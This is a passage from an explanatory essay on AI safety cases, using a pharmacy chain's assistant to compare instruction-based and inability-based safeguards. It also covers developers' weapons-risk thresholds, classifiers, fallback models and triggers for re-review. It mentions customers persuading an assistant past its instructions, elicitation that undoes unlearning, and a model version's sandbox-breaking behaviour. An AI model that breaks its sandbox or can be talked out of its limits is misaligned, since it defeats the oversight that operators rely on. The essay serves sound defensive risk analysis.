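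With the instruction alone, the expected number of violations in a year is then 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and the chance of having none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. With the inability claim alone, the expected number is 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 15, but there is a 95 per cent chance of none. If the chain removes the tool and also gives the instruction, a customer gets money only if a route exists, the attempt would succeed through that route, and the instruction fails. If the failures are independent, the expected number is 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.15.

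| Basis | Expected violations | Chance of none | Violations in the worst 5 per cent of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10 | 0.004% | 16 or more |
| Inability | 15 | 95% | About 300 |
| Both, failing independently | 0.15 | 95% | About 3 |

On these figures, the instruction leads to fewer violations on average. Inability would have the lower average only if the chance of a missed route were below 3.3 per cent, since 0.033 × 0.3 is about 0.01. But if the chain's limit is ten violations a year, the instruction would exceed it in about 42 per cent of years, whereas inability would almost certainly stay within it unless the claim of inability is false. A manager who compares the chances of staying within the limit will therefore choose inability, despite its higher average.

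The 5 per cent is the chance that the route exists. If it does, it exists every year until someone closes it, so the figure doesn't mean one bad year in twenty. The violations would be easy to notice, because 300 payments a year is nearly one a day. If accounts checked the payments weekly and closed the route after the first week, there would be about six violations instead of 300, and the expected number would fall from 15 to 0.3. The instruction fails about once every five weeks, and rewording the prompt after one failure may not prevent the next.

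Testing is also better at detecting the large failure. If a route worked 30 per cent of the time, ten independent test complaints would all miss it only 2.8 per cent of the time. Ten clean results would reduce a 5 per cent probability that such a route exists to about 0.15 per cent. Most of the doubt that remains after a good test is about untested routes and later changes.

### Why two safeguards may fail together

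The figure of 0.15 assumes that the instruction fails no more often in the conversations where a missed route would work. This is optimistic, because a customer persistent enough to talk the assistant out of its instruction is also more likely than most to find the route. If everyone who got past the instruction also got paid whenever a route existed, the expected number would be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

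The risk is greater when the same cause can defeat both safeguards. An engineer who forgot about goodwill vouchers when he removed the payment tools will probably forget them again when he writes the instruction. A software update that reconnects the payment tool may also replace the prompt. Suppose the 5% chance that a route is open includes a 2% chance that whatever opened it also disabled the instruction. The expected number is then 0.02 × 300 + 0.03 × 3 = 6.09, about forty times the original estimate.

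So a second safeguard helps the chain more if different people maintain it and it depends on different software. The signature rule in accounts is a good example, because the website team can't remove it by accident.

### How severity changes the answer

If each violation costs the chain a $30 refund, the average annual cost is $300 when relying on the instruction and $450 when relying on the inability claim. Both amounts are too small to matter much, so the chain might reasonably choose whichever option makes the better assistant.

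If a single violation is intolerable, the chance of having none matters most, and inability is a much better basis than an instruction. Adding an instruction to inability raises that chance only from 95 to 95.2 per cent, because if a route exists, about three customers still get through despite the instruction. The developer would do better to work on reducing the 5 per cent chance that a route exists.

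Some harms grow faster than the number of violations. A regulator might overlook three wrong doses but close the service after 300. In such cases the added instruction is very valuable, although it hardly changes the chance of a year without violations.

Even a small doubt about an inability claim is too large when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues' sketch limits the yearly chance of a catastrophe to one in ten million. A developer that is 95 per cent sure of its inability claim would still have to show that, if the claim is false, the yearly chance is below one in 500,000. It probably could not show this from the failed tests alone.

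### How laboratories have decided

Developers of the most capable models face this problem with requests for help with weapons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and ties them to AI Safety Levels (ASL). Under the version in force in 2025, Anthropic had to apply stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic hadn't yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The baseline level, ASL-2, included training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

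According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the next level, ASL-3, while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It said it had not yet determined whether the model's capabilities required these protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if they didn't. Anthropic used ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would provide the kind of help ASL-3 is meant to prevent, according to a summary of the weapons tests in its *System card* (2025). It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

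The new protections were mostly controls in Clymer and colleagues' sense. Classifiers monitored the model's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow class of harmful information, and more than 100 security measures protected the weights from theft. Anthropic aimed the classifiers at long, step-by-step help with weapons. It did not try to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, a nerve agent. That is sensible for weapons, because one such fact provides little help in making them, but a pharmacy that copied the policy would leave doses unprotected, because a dose is also a single, commonly available fact.

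OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model with a web browser, a terminal for running code with limited network access, and connections to services such as Google Drive (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as "High" capability for biological risk. The threshold was the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and chose the classification as a precaution. It later classified gpt-5-thinking as "High" for the same reason.

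Each company stopped relying on the claim that its model was unable to cause harm when its tests could no longer support that claim, as a safety case requires. Neither waited for proof that its model was dangerous.

By September 2026 Anthropic was using both bases for the same model. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

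For known weapons, Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards, including real-time classifiers. It did not find clear proof of the capability here either. Anthropic (2026) wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1, a slightly earlier model, that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold.

For novel weapons, Anthropic bases its safety claim on the model's inability. Expert testers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to generate new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice. Anthropic concludes that the model can't substitute for scarce human experts. It still restricts access to biology research that people could use for harm as well as good, so there is already a safeguard in place if the inability claim is wrong.

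A claim that rests on a list of weaknesses can fail with the next model. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. Graders estimated that reproducing the testers' reports without the model would have taken people 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the judgement but objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what higher score would have changed it. The objection is fair, and a deployer can easily avoid it by writing down before the test which result would refute the claim. The pharmacy might write that one unusual dosing schedule, given correctly several times, would refute its claim.

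Even a small model may now be classed as reaching one of these thresholds. Anthropic treats Claude Haiku 5.5, which it released in October 2026 and describes as its most capable small model, as having reached CB-1. The model scored about as high as Claude Sonnet 5 or higher on four automated tests. The classification is cautious, and Anthropic ran only automated tests, without human experts. But in May 2025, the company released Sonnet 4, then its mid-sized model, with baseline protections. A deployer who concluded from this in 2025 that a smaller model was a safe choice would have to check again.

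Developers can also combine the bases by pairing a safeguard with a less capable model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers it instead, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes. Opus 4.8 answers requests about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers those about biology. The user still gets an answer, but its quality is limited by the older model's abilities.

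Falling back to an older model works if that model is too weak to cause the harm. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, so for known weapons the fallback still depends on Opus 5's own safeguards. The fallback wouldn't help a pharmacy, because the older model could also give common doses.

### What should reopen the decision

A safety case describes a system at a particular time, and several kinds of change can make it out of date.

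| Change | What it can undo | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, or new data in an old one | Inability claims about knowledge and about action | Trace what the tool can reach, then test with the tools off and on |
| A new or upgraded connected model | Any claim that rests on the smaller model's limits, and the measured obedience of the old advisor | Test the models together |
| Fine-tuning | Both bases | Both sets of tests |
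| Better elicitation | Inability claims, although the system is the same | Test again with the new method |
| A new model version or policy from the supplier | The measured failure rate of an instruction | Measure it again |
| A confirmed violation | Whichever claim it contradicts | Find the cause, then decide again |

Better elicitation is the easiest change to miss because it can happen without anyone at the chain doing anything. When a researcher publishes a cheaper way to draw out hidden knowledge, last year's clean test becomes weaker evidence. The chain has to either make someone responsible for noticing such advances or repeat the tests on a fixed date.

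Suppliers can also change a restriction without the deployer's involvement. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Most biologists probably welcomed the change, but a business that had relied on those blocks as its second safeguard would have lost many of them without changing its own code.

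Rewriting a safety case after every small change would be tedious, so developers allow a buffer. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes one for a year's expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, and for further training that uses over 10 per cent of the computing used in the original training. When these buffers run out, the developer must prepare a new case. In 2025 Anthropic required new tests once a model was notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for how efficiently training uses it), or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic tested it voluntarily.

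A limit based on computing would mislead the pharmacy chain. If it fine-tuned the small build on 50,000 new dialogues of 500 tokens each, it would use 25 million tokens, or 0.00025 per cent of a ten-trillion-token original training run. Yet in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, about two million tokens of medical text undid the most durable removal they tested. The content of the new text matters more than its length. Buhl and colleagues can permit so much further training only because their case would already have to show that the model stays harmless after it. The chain has not shown this, so it should test after every round of fine-tuning. The six-month rule suits it better, as a deadline for checking new elicitation methods.

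The standard may also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research, so two statements that a model is "below the threshold", made months apart, may refer to different thresholds. If the pharmacy's managers raise their limit from ten violations a year to fifty, the same test results will support a different conclusion. The record should state the limit and the date it was set.

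### The pharmacy's record

The chain in the example chooses the large model, with no payment tool or connection to any other model. Either build would have been adequate for the risk to money, but with both the chain has to rely on an instruction about doses. The large model is likely to follow that instruction better, and to give fewer wrong doses when it fails to follow it. It costs $20,000 a year to run, compared with $2,000 for the other build.

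Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker acts on it. The chain can divide the work the same way without hiring anyone. Its record might look like this example, in which the test results are invented.

| Entry | Dosing advice on prescription drugs | Money for a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Ten customers a year, out of 20,000 who ask | Ten customers a year, out of 1,000 who try |
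| Can we put it out of reach? | No: we found no suitable model without the knowledge | Yes: staff handle refunds |
| What we rely on | An instruction to refer the customer to a pharmacist | Inability: no tool leads to a payment without a manager's signature |
| Second safeguard | A filter that blocks replies stating an amount and a frequency | An instruction not to request or promise money |
| Evidence | 6,000 independent test conversations with no dose stated | A map of everything the tools reach; 100 invented complaints, none paid without a signature |
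| What the system can call | Stock lookup, without label text or repeat dates | Complaint form; lookup of the customer's own orders |
| Weakest point | "How many boxes for a month?" gets past both safeguards | Staff honour a promise made in the chat |
| Who can change this | Model supplier, website team, stock team | Website team, accounts department, supplier of the branch software |
| Reviewer | Chief pharmacist | Head of accounts |
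| Who accepts the remaining risk | Operations director | Operations director |
| When to switch it off | Three confirmed doses in a month | One payment without a signature |
| Next review | After any change listed above, or in six months | After any change listed above, or in six months |

Switching the assistant off after three doses in a month is a compromise. If the true rate were exactly ten a year, the chain would see three or more in about one month in twenty, so it will occasionally switch off an assistant that is within its limit.

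Suppose the supplier replaces the large model in March. The chief pharmacist has to review the dosing column again, because all 6,000 conversations tested the old version. The head of accounts can leave most of the money column alone, because the new model has the same tools and accounts still requires a signature. She only needs to check whether the new model promises refunds more readily than the old one.
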